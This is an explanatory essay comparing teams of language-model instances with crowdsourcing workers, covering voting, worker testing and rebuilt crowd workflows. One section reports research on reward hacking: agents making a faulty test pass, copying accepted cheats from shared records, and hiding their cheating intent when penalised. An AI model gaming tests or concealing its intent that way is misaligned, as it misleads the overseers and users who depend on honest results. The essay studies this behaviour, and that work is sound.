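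A model's answers to any one question scattered independently around an average, but that average was usually far from the truth. Every copy shared this error, which made up about 91% of the variation in the errors. Averaging removes only the scatter, so a team of 30 copies had an error just 1.7% lower than a single copy's and was worth about 1.1 independent answers. If the answers had scattered around the truth instead, averaging 30 of them would have cut the error by at least 74%.

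The same is true of the misleading photographs. A designer who asks again learns more precisely what the model tends to answer, but not whether that answer is right.

Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers more than four times as spread out but changed the team's error by at most about 1%. In mixed teams of five models, giving each member a different template for breaking down the problem lowered the error by 4.6%, though this could be chance, since the researchers tried six changes to the prompts. A team of five different models of similar accuracy did 6.6% better than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

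The copies also saw each other's answers and revised their own twice. Disagreement within the teams fell by 93%, but the shared part of the error hardly changed. Copies that reread only their own earlier answers improved at least as much. A designer who saw a team's five estimates nearly converge might have taken the agreement as evidence that they were right. The copies had mostly made their shared mistake before the discussion began, whereas the workers who agreed on a wrong reading of the blurred passage had influenced each other toward a mistake that others could avoid.

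These were fairly small models, and the researchers had turned off extended reasoning. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested larger ones. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation questions 30 times each, and also combined ten answers from each of the three. They report that averaging reduced the error almost every time. Since the error of an average mathematically can't exceed the average error of the answers in it, only the size of the reduction is informative.

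Averaging helped much more in some cases than in others. Gemini's individual estimates of how many units of blood people donate each day were off by 17% on average, but their average was off by only 1% because some were too high and others too low. Claude's individual estimates for the same question were off by 65% on average, and their average was off by 55%. Claude's estimates of an online retailer's share price were close together and all on the same side of the true price, so averaging them didn't help.

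The mixed group had the lowest error on three of the eight questions. It had the highest error on only one, where every group's error was below 1%. Mixing models therefore reduces the risk of relying on a poor model when a designer doesn't know which is best for a particular question, though it usually doesn't beat the best one. Eight questions are too few to estimate how much it reduces that risk.

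Different instructions don't seem to help much with mathematics either. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b attempt each of 50 olympiad problems eight times and chose the answer by vote. With one prompt for all eight attempts, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Nitarach also gave some of the attempts other strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backward from the constraints. Three such mixtures solved between 38 and 40 problems, and three other temperatures gave scores between 37 and 40. Runs with a single prompt ranged from 34 to 42, so none of these differences means much. A smaller model from the same family averaged only 31.0 with the same number of attempts.

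The competition's organizers estimated that the larger model would answer about 45 or 46 of the problems correctly at least once in 20 attempts. The best score by voting was 42, so a good verifier might pick out some correct answers that lose the vote to a more common wrong answer.

Giving the instances different material may be more useful than giving them different instructions on how to think. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to pick out members of the public among the speakers in recordings of council meetings. The model did this three times with different material, such as a fixed set of examples or a sliding window of the recording. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Between 24% and 30% of each version's mistakes were unique to that version.

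A gain of one point over the best version is small, but this kind of variety is easy to produce because an orchestrator controls exactly what each instance sees. For the bicycle guide, three instances with listings from three different websites would probably give a better price estimate than three with the same listings, since a quirk of one website would affect only one instance.

### A million steps without an error

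The best result for designing agents like a crowd came in November 2025 from a system called MAKER. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Language models of the time could reliably solve the puzzle by themselves only up to five or six disks.

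MAKER gave every move to separate instances of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model. Each instance received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returned one move and the resulting position, which went to the instances handling the next move. No instance received any information about the other million moves. Meyerson and colleagues advise against giving agents human roles and prefer "micro-roles", which closely fits the comparison with crowdsourcing.

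At each move, the system collected answers until one had *k* more votes than any other. To see why this works, suppose there are only two possible answers, and each vote is right with probability *p*. If the first answer has *a* votes and the second has *b*, the votes are

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*a* − *b*)

times as likely if the first answer is right as they would be if the second were. So only the lead matters. If neither answer had an advantage beforehand, an answer that leads by *d* votes is right with probability

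1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*)

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that when each voter is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time. A 2–0 majority is equally reliable. Stopping as soon as the lead reaches *k* therefore makes every decision equally reliable, and the system asks for extra votes only on moves where the instances disagree.

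The whole puzzle succeeds only if every step is right. For *s* steps, the probability is the one-step figure multiplied by itself *s* times:

P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

The table shows what this gives when each vote is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a given step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of finishing with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
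| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a larger lead in votes improves reliability with less extra work than most other methods. Each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely. Raising the lead from three to four adds only about one vote per step and nearly triples the chance of a perfect run. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a job a hundred times as long needs about one more vote per step.

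However, the steps have to be very small. If each instance made 1,000 moves before the others voted on its work, almost every answer would contain a mistake. By the team's formula, reaching the same reliability this way would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on every move.

The system also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. In early tests, such answers often came from instances whose reasoning had gone wrong. One instance misread which disks it could move, found that the rules no longer made sense, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached its output limit. The error rate was around one in a thousand for shorter answers but about one in ten for those above 700 tokens. The system could have repaired the format and kept the answer, but discarding it and asking again cost very little.

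With a required lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. At an error rate of one in a thousand per vote, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of an error-free run, so the result wasn't just luck.

### What the million-step result depends on

The calculation assumes that the votes on each step are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. To test the first assumption, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that both runs got wrong. That rules out a large overlap in their errors, but with an error rate of around one in a thousand, each run would have made only about ten mistakes, so a modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed.

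The full run showed some correlation between errors. If all the steps were equally hard and the votes independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. Without the rule about discarding suspect answers, both would have been wrong much more often. The rule removed some of these shared mistakes, which the team thinks was its main benefit.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. At that step, one peg held eleven disks, which the input listed from bottom to top. Some instances read the first number in the list, 14, as the top disk instead of the last number, 2, so they all chose the same illegal move. Luckily, they wrote down the resulting position in two different ways. The system counted answers as the same only if both the move and the position matched, so the wrong votes split between two candidates, and the right answer eventually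 pulled ahead.

A single unreliable step could have ruined the run. Suppose that at one of the million steps, each instance had been right 45% of the time and had otherwise given the same wrong answer. The right answer would have won only 35% of the time with a required lead of three, and 12% with a lead of ten, because a larger required lead makes the more common answer more likely to win. The whole run can't be more reliable than its worst step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models.

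The other condition is that somebody already knew the steps. Every prompt contained the complete strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A short program can follow these instructions a million times almost instantly. The team chose the puzzle because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, not whether they can come up with one. In CrowdForge, a designer also laid out the stages beforehand, but the workers had to decide what belonged in an article about New York.

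In a smaller experiment, the team also had instances divide the task. The instances proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, this solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is essentially Turkomatic's procedure, and it worked here without people. But multiplication has well-known methods and one right answer, so the instances were likely to propose sensible ways to split the problem.

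Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit. An instance given only one small step has little opportunity to do harm, people can audit each step separately, and instances that run independently would find it hard to collude. The argument about collusion, like the voting, depends on the instances differing from one another. If copies of one model share a harmful tendency, they may all act on it at the same step without communicating, and the harmful action would then win the vote.

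For most complex work, nobody can write out the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this finely, or would take too much computation to divide well. One puzzle in Ought's programming relay, on which 41 players in a row left the same faulty line of code in place, may have been such a problem. It's hard to think of a small question about that line that instances could have voted on, unless somebody already suspected where the mistake was.

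## Testing workers and catching poor effort

In a simple majority vote, a worker who guesses counts as much as one who reads carefully. Requesters on Mechanical Turk therefore also tried to find out how good each worker was, so they could turn away the worst or give more weight to the best. This helped because crowd workers differ so much. Testing copies of one model serves a different purpose, because the copies don't differ as much.

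### Tests, ratings and questions that require reading

A requester can require workers to pass a qualification test before taking a task. The test shows whether someone can do the work, but not whether they will keep trying after they pass. Gold questions, which have known answers, help check this because the requester mixes them into the ordinary work and workers don't know which ones they are.

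Suppose a requester uses ten gold questions with two possible answers each and blocks anyone who gets fewer than eight right. Someone who guesses has a 5.5% chance of passing, and a good worker who answers 90% of questions correctly has a 93% chance. But a mediocre worker who answers 70% correctly still has a 38% chance. Ten questions are enough to catch most guessers but too few to separate mediocre workers from good ones.

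Requesters could also check a worker's approval rating, the share of past tasks that other requesters had accepted. A common rule was to admit only workers with a rating of at least 95%. The rating is informative only if requesters reject bad work, and many may not bother when a task pays a few cents. If they reject one bad result in ten, a worker who does 40% of tasks badly still has a 96% rating. *A panel for lemons* (2019) drew on five studies with 1,875 workers to examine how overly positive ratings can make reputations on Mechanical Turk less informative. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser et al., 2023) cites observations that the 95% rule no longer worked.

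Gold questions don't work for matters of opinion, which have no right answer. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) had this problem in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, when they paid workers five cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article and suggest improvements. Nearly half the suggestions were useless. For example, some workers wrote "None" or pasted the same sentence under every article.

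In a second experiment with the same pay, workers first had to count the article's references, images and sections, and give four to six keywords that summarized it. The researchers could check the counts, and it was hard to choose sensible keywords without reading the article.

| | Original task | With checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings collected | 210 | 277 |
| Useless comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
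| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with ratings by Wikipedia administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Workers clearly put in more effort, although they must have spent some of the extra time on the extra questions. The evidence that their ratings improved is weaker. Each correlation is based on only 14 articles, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.66 could easily be chance. Kittur and colleagues recommend designing tasks so that faking a believable answer takes at least as much effort as giving an honest one. They also suggest that checkable questions warn workers that someone will look at their answers.

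In the first experiment, 8 of the 58 workers produced 90 of the 123 responses that the researchers flagged as suspicious, so blocking those eight would have removed nearly three quarters of them.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

Somebody has to answer gold questions before a requester can use them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate without any known answers. They had errors in patient records in mind, and crowdsourcing researchers later applied the method to online workers. It goes as follows:

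1. Guess the right answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how often each worker was right.
3. Vote again, giving more weight to the more accurate workers, and calculate how probable each answer now is.
4. Use those probabilities to estimate each worker's accuracy again, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose workers A, B and C each sort the same 100 photographs into road bikes and mountain bikes. All three agree on 47 photographs. A disagrees with the other two on 11, B on 21 and C on 21. If the majority is always right, A is right on 89 photographs, and B and C on 79 each.

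A worker who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) in the next vote. A's weight is 2.09 and the others' are 1.32 each, so B and C together still outvote A. But A now has an estimated 36% chance of being right on the 11 disputed photographs, up from zero under the majority vote. B and C therefore get less credit for those photographs, which lowers their weights in the next round.

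| Round | A's estimated accuracy | B's and C's estimated accuracy | Chance that A is right against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 73% | 53% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The procedure takes dozens of rounds to reach its final estimates, and Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". From the third round on, the weighted vote always follows A. If the final estimates are right, following A gives about 95 correct answers, compared with 89 for a majority vote.

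B and C no longer affect any result, but the method could not have identified A as more accurate without their labels. A agrees with each of them on 68 photographs, while they agree with each other on only 58. If B and C were more accurate than A, they would agree with each other more often.

With only two workers, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method on labels from two models and started the estimates from 400 human labels.

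The example uses one accuracy figure per worker. The full method estimates a table for each worker, called a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that the worker puts an item from one class into another (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2016). The table is useful because some errors are predictable. A worker who has mixed up the two names and calls every road bike a mountain bike, and vice versa, would fail every gold question, but a requester could swap the labels back. Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, developed a score that separates this correctable bias from real error, so that requesters wouldn't block people whose answers they could still use.

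The method also assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If C had copied all of B's answers, A would have disagreed with both on about 32 photographs. The method would then have estimated B's and C's accuracy at 100% and A's at only 68%.

### Testing a model instead of a worker

A requester can improve a crowd by blocking careless workers, because their replacements are probably more careful. This doesn't work for model instances, because a replacement has the same weights and, under the same prompt, the same error rates. A gold question therefore measures the model and the prompt together, and a designer unhappy with the result has to change one of them. The designer can still reasonably discard individual answers, as MAKER did with those that ran too long.

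The advantage of using copies of one model is that a single test covers them all. If a requester asks 100 workers ten gold questions each, each worker's accuracy has to be estimated from only ten answers. For a worker who is right 90% of the time, that estimate has a margin of error of roughly 19 percentage points. A designer who asks one model 1,000 gold questions can measure its accuracy to within about two points, however many copies are used.

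The requester could give every worker the same ten questions, but the designer needs 1,000 different ones, because another copy of the model would mostly repeat the first copy's answers. The designer's result also applies only to that version of the model, that prompt, and work similar to the test questions.

*CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a labeling system that hides gold questions among the other items and records which kinds of mistake each model or person makes. It then adds guidelines based on the language model's mistakes to the model's prompt for the next round. On one task, sorting posts about natural disasters into four categories, the system reached 89.4% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4o mini alone.

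Much of that came from people, who labeled 15% of the items. Each of their three rounds raised accuracy by nearly three points, while a second pass by the language model added less than a tenth of a point. The easy items were done by then, so this isn't a fair test of the guidelines. A prompt rewritten this way also needs new gold questions, because it now fits the old ones.

### Weighting a pool of different models

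Different models have different error rates, so methods for weighting workers could be more useful for a pool that mixes models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method when several models label the same items and each may have its own systematic bias.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version that used one reliability figure per model, with nine small models and 1,560 questions. A majority vote was right 63.0% of the time, below the best single model's 75.0%, because many of the models were weak. Estimating reliabilities from the models' agreement alone raised the vote's accuracy to 72.3%.

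The team then had each model answer eight times and counted how often it gave each answer. Combining these counts gave 71.4% accuracy with equal weights, 76.9% with the estimated weights, and 76.2% with weights based on known answers. The estimated weights did well for a method that uses no known answers, but most of the gain over the best model came from arithmetic problems, where that model was weak. The method was also badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 99% in its chosen answers.

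Estimating a full confusion matrix takes a lot of data. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined five models' scores for news summaries on a five-point scale, so Dawid and Skene's method had to estimate a table with 25 entries for each model. With 1,600 summaries, it matched human ratings clearly better than a plain average did (a correlation of 0.555 against 0.521), but with 50 it had almost no advantage (0.529 against 0.526). Ahn's own method estimates only how reliable each model is and how severely it scores, and it still reached 0.550 with 50 summaries. Weighting helped most when some models agreed with the rest of the pool much more than others did, which a designer can check without human labels.

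If all the models are fairly good, a plain vote may be enough. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) used one for its eleven models, citing earlier research in which simple voting beat more complex methods for groups of 10 to 20 good annotators.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give an example with three judges in which a rule that assumes independence gives the wrong answer almost 100% probability, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each judge. They also prove that such a rule can keep making mistakes no matter how many judges a designer adds, even if every judge is better than chance. Their alternative estimates how strongly each pair of judges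 tends to vote together, and it outperformed the older methods in three tests. But when Rozza and colleagues tried to allow for shared errors, accuracy fell slightly.

### Why people and models cut corners

The workers who rated Wikipedia articles could earn more by hurrying. At five cents for a minute and a half of work, they made $2 an hour, and at the slower pace of the second experiment they made about 73 cents an hour. Someone who pasted in a stock comment after 30 seconds could make $6 an hour, provided nobody rejected the work.

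A model earns nothing by finishing early. Its poor work often just means that the task was too hard or the briefing too thin, but training can also teach it to cut corners. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that score well. If it writes a program that passes tests by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers, training reinforces that trick along with honest solutions. Researchers call this reward hacking.

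*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reviews research in which reward hacking learned on some tasks carried over to unrelated ones. It also cites other research in which models penalized for reasoning openly about cheating learned to hide their intention and kept cheating.

The two causes call for different remedies. A requester can change a crowd worker's incentives immediately by paying more or making cheating take longer. Someone who only uses a model can't change what its training rewarded, but can choose a different model or a check that is harder to pass without doing the work. Asking a model to count an article's references is a poor check, because the model can count them in a moment without judging the article.

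### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told them not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

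Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The main cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

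Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, both supported by evidence. The "accepted" label may work as permission, since agents copied the same code less often when Vaid changed only the label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why so many copied a cheat marked as rejected.

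Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code was marked as accepted. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The planted agent's six neighbors made up only about 3% of the other agents, so most of the early cheating must have started independently of it. Agents may have been responding to honest neighbors whose correct code had failed, since seeing such failures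 raised cheating in a separate experiment. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary work, where an agent can usually pass the tests honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, the results give designers a good reason to keep instances as isolated as crowd workers were meant to be. Team size alone doesn't seem to matter much, because only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record.

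Many designs show workers earlier attempts, including the iterative process that Little and colleagues tested. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which serve much the same purpose as gold questions. Removing rejected cheats from the record would probably also help, though Vaid hasn't tested this.

Handing work to a new instance with a short set of notes seems much safer than continuing a long conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70% of the time on the next problem in the same conversation, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

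Isolation can't stop cheating that starts separately in each copy. If 30 of 68 agents cheat after reading one sentence about acceptance, and an orchestrator sends the same sentence to a thousand isolated instances, hundreds of them will probably cheat.

Isolated agents also can't warn each other. After seeing one teammate's unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 of 80 when one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 of 80 after two warnings. In another experiment, warnings were much less effective if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. 82% of warned agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

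## Crowdsourcing workflows run with language models as the workers

If the crowd comparison is right, a workflow designed for crowd workers should still work when model instances do the same steps. Two groups of researchers tested this in 2023 by rebuilding published workflows, including those of CrowdForge, Turkomatic and Soylent, with a model in place of the people. The rebuilt workflows often beat a single prompt, but many needed changes first.

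### A class assignment

*LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assignment from a Carnegie Mellon University course taught by Wu, who had earlier introduced chaining with Terry and Cai. Each student chose one of seven crowdsourcing workflows and wrote prompts that had a model do each subtask. The student also wrote a single prompt for the whole job and compared the two approaches on at least three test cases. All the students used text-davinci-003, OpenAI's most capable model when Wu designed the assignment.

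Three classmates graded each rebuild, which counted as correct if its average grade for faithfulness was above three out of five. It counted as effective if the student who built it judged it better than the single prompt on most test cases.

| Workflow | Sample job | Rebuilds | Correct | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce (CrowdForge) | Writing an essay | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| HumorTools | Writing news satire | 4 | 3 | 1 |
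| Iterative process (Little and colleagues) | Brainstorming | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sorting by microtasks | Putting items in order | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Find-fix-verify (Soylent) | Shortening text | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Price-divide-solve (Turkomatic) | Writing an essay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labeling through simple questions | Marking who did what in a sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 19 | 16 | 10 |

(The total should apparently be 20, the number of submissions Wu and colleagues analyzed.) Most students rebuilt the workflow, but only about half thought it had been worth the effort. The counts are a poor basis for ranking the workflows because students chose their own test cases, made up their own quality measures and judged their own work. Their accounts of what went wrong are more useful.

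The model was better at producing material than at deciding what to keep. HumorTools offers crowd workers eight kinds of subtask and lets them choose which to do and in what order. One student found that the model could pick out the important details of a headline and list related ideas, but couldn't turn them into jokes. Only one of the four students noticed that the subtasks had no fixed order, and that student successfully used just four of the eight. With all eight, the model had too much material to combine and could pursue one aim at the expense of another. One student complained that it focused on making the joke sarcastic and lost the humor.

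The student who rebuilt Turkomatic's procedure had the same trouble when merging results. Some subtasks returned conflicting facts, and the finished essay gave a university two mascots, a Scot and an owl. Wu and colleagues suggest that people drop redundant or doubtful material without being told to, which may be why few crowd workflows include a step for removing it.

They also think people can balance several aims at once, while a model needs to be told which one matters most. One student's version of Soylent asked the model for many kinds of writing problem in the find stage, and it mostly found spelling errors and missed wordy phrases. But Soylent's original crowd workers also sometimes corrected only the more obvious of two errors in a passage. The study included no crowd workers, so its claims about people rest on the original papers and other research.

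Another student asked the model for passages to shorten, and it returned heavily rewritten sentences. The software couldn't put the shortened versions back because those sentences didn't appear in the original text. Soylent's workers had selected text with a mouse, so they could only mark words that were there. The web page's interface made crowd workflows more reliable, and a designer who copies only the written instructions loses that benefit.

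All three students who rebuilt the iterative process found that later ideas closely resembled earlier ones, as Little and colleagues had found with company names. A short instruction seemed to fix this. One student told the model that the earlier ideas were low quality and that it should avoid their pitfalls, and another asked for ideas that differed from the first set. Wu and colleagues doubt that this would work on crowd workers, who find it hard to disregard an example they have seen.

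Two of the three students who rebuilt Soylent left out its final vote. One of them explained that models don't vary in effort and accuracy as people do. Wu and colleagues object that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a vote could still remove bad rewrites. They are right about mistakes that most copies of the model don't make.

### Three workflows rebuilt in detail

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues began with the survey mentioned earlier. Their first search found 313 papers on crowdsourcing and 180 on chains, which they narrowed to 68 and 39. They kept only workflows in which one worker's output became another's input, which excluded simple voting.

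They distinguish *tactics* from *strategies*. A tactic is a concrete part of a workflow, such as having five workers answer the same question. A strategy is a general way of using tactics to reach a goal, such as seeking varied answers. They identify eight strategies, including checking results, giving workers enough context, fitting subtasks to what workers can do, and letting the user guide the outcome.

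The chains in the survey used a narrower range of designs than the crowdsourcing workflows. Nine of the 39 chaining papers used nothing more complex than a straight sequence of steps, compared with one of the 68 crowdsourcing papers. Crowdsourcing researchers had also worked more on tasks without a single right answer, and more often let workers communicate. Much of what they had learned was therefore still untested on models in 2023.

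The team then rebuilt three workflows with gpt-3.5-turbo. They chose workflows whose results a user could adjust afterwards, such as Soylent, which has a slider for length.

The first was Cascade, which sorts a list of items into a taxonomy, or tree of categories. Workers suggest categories for the items, vote for the best suggestions, and decide which of the remaining categories fit each item. Software then deletes very small categories, merges similar ones, and arranges the rest into a tree. The team tested it on three lists of 67 to 100 nouns, including one of types of indoor scenes.

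When a single prompt asked for the whole taxonomy, 83.7% of the results left out at least one item. Across 129 of these taxonomies, the model also added 51 items that weren't on the list. The rebuilt Cascade didn't omit or add any items, which its design more or less guaranteed because software kept the list and sent every item through the whole process.

Cascade's taxonomies were also more detailed, with 19 to 24 categories on three or four levels, while the single prompt produced two to eight categories on one level. The team counted 11 mistakes by each method in matching items to categories, although Cascade had many more categories to match. But Cascade averaged about 18,900 model calls and 44 minutes, compared with one call and 24 seconds for the single prompt. Most of Cascade's calls were only to check whether one item belonged in one category.

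That is a lot of calls if the main aim is to avoid losing items. Parameswaran and colleagues solved a similar problem with fewer. They asked Claude 2 to put 100 words in alphabetical order, and it left out four to seven of them in each of three trials. They then deleted any words it had invented and had it compare each missing word with words already in the list to find where it belonged. The final lists were complete and almost perfectly ordered. Crowdsourcing research gave them the idea of following a rough pass with finer comparisons.

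They also had gpt-3.5-turbo rank 20 ice cream flavors by how chocolatey they are. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a human ranking, a single prompt scored 0.53, rating each flavor separately scored 0.55, and comparing every possible pair scored 0.74. Splitting the job into separate ratings therefore hardly helped, but asking which of two flavors is more chocolatey helped a good deal. The 190 comparisons used about 85 times as many tokens as the single prompt.

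### Shortening texts and writing stories

For the second rebuild, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran Soylent's three stages on 100 news articles. A single prompt that asked for a shorter version produced about 126 words on average, whatever length the user wanted. Adding a target length to the prompt helped, mostly for targets near 100 words. The rebuilt Soylent hit longer targets much more precisely but did badly on very short ones. The original Soylent also made only modest cuts.

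The team also described the find, fix and verify stages in one prompt, so a single instance did all three. The results resembled those of the full workflow but were less accurate. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from following the three stages, even without separate workers. The full workflow averaged 127 calls and 105 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the three-stage prompt.

On the five texts from the original Soylent study, the team could compare the model's edits directly with the crowd's.

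| | Edits to phrases | Edits to whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 42 | 12 |
| Model instances | 12 | 36 |

Crowd workers mostly trimmed phrases, while the model mostly changed whole sentences. The model also deleted examples and justifications that a writer who only wanted tighter wording might have preferred to keep. Its versions were grammatical, unlike some of the crowd's, but both had abrupt transitions because find-fix-verify has different workers edit different parts of the text separately.

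The third workflow, Mechanical Novel, writes short stories. Workers draft a story in several scenes from a one-sentence idea, such as a man whose runaway hot air balloon takes him to a city in the sky. They then repeatedly suggest changes, vote on them and revise the story. The team ran the workflow with the model on five ideas and paid crowd workers to compare the results with stories from a single prompt.

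| Quality | Votes for the workflow | Votes for the single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 137 | 63 |
| Imagery | 124 | 76 |
| Style | 118 | 82 |
| Overall | 112 | 88 |
| Coherence | 97 | 103 |
| Technical quality | 97 | 103 |
| Plot | 93 | 107 |

The preference for the workflow's originality and imagery is clear, at least for these five pairs of stories. The overall result is much less certain, because a split at least as uneven as 112 to 88 would happen about one time in ten if voters had no real preference. The differences in coherence, technical quality and plot could easily be chance too. Length may also have influenced the voters. In a related test, where a single prompt had to produce several versions of each story, those versions averaged 276 words and the workflow's stories averaged 643.

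When the team read the stories themselves, they found problems with coherence. Three of the workflow's stories revealed the same information more than once, and another confusingly used "she" for two characters. The model had revised one scene at a time with only a summary of the rest, because the whole story and the instructions wouldn't fit in its context window. The process took about 2,400 calls and 24 minutes per story.

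The workflow gave users better control over the plot, letting them choose which suggested changes to include. About 98% of the changes that appeared in a story were meant to be there, compared with 77% when a single prompt had to write several versions of a story with different combinations of changes.

### What had to change for models

None of the three workflows worked well with the crowd's instructions simply pasted into prompts. The main changes were these:

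| Problem with the model | Change to the workflow |
|---|---|
| It ran several items together when categorizing them | One item per prompt, where Cascade's crowd workers had received eight |
| It handled combined instructions badly | Separate prompts for editing, merging and deleting phrases |
| Parallel instances gave similar answers | A different prompt for each instance, and a check for repeated suggestions |
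| It marked phrases that weren't in the text and altered quotations | A program to check that the phrase exists and the quotations are unchanged |
| Its "shortened" phrases weren't always shorter | A program to compare the lengths |
| Its votes could name an option that didn't exist | Numbered options |
| Long texts didn't fit in its context window | Ten sentences at a time for Soylent, and summaries for stories |

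Several of these changes are programmed checks that do what a web page had done for crowd workers. They are reliable and take little compute, but a crude rule can throw away good work. The team rejected any revised scene more than one and a half times as long as the original, which removed many richly descriptive revisions and sometimes left a scene with no revision.

Soylent's voters checked rewrites for bad grammar and changes of meaning. The grammar check mattered less with a language model, because its grammar was mostly fine, but the model had to be told to leave quotations alone, which crowd workers had done without instruction. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that asking the model about one specific fault worked better than asking about quality in general, though it was still poor at noticing when a rewrite had changed the meaning.

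Getting varied suggestions for the stories took several attempts. At first, the model kept making generic ones, such as adding more detail. When the team gave it a list of earlier suggestions to avoid, the new ones seemed to become more like those on the list. Wu's students reported the opposite, but neither group tested this systematically. The team suspected that its prompt was too long and combined two tasks, while the students had a simpler brainstorming task.

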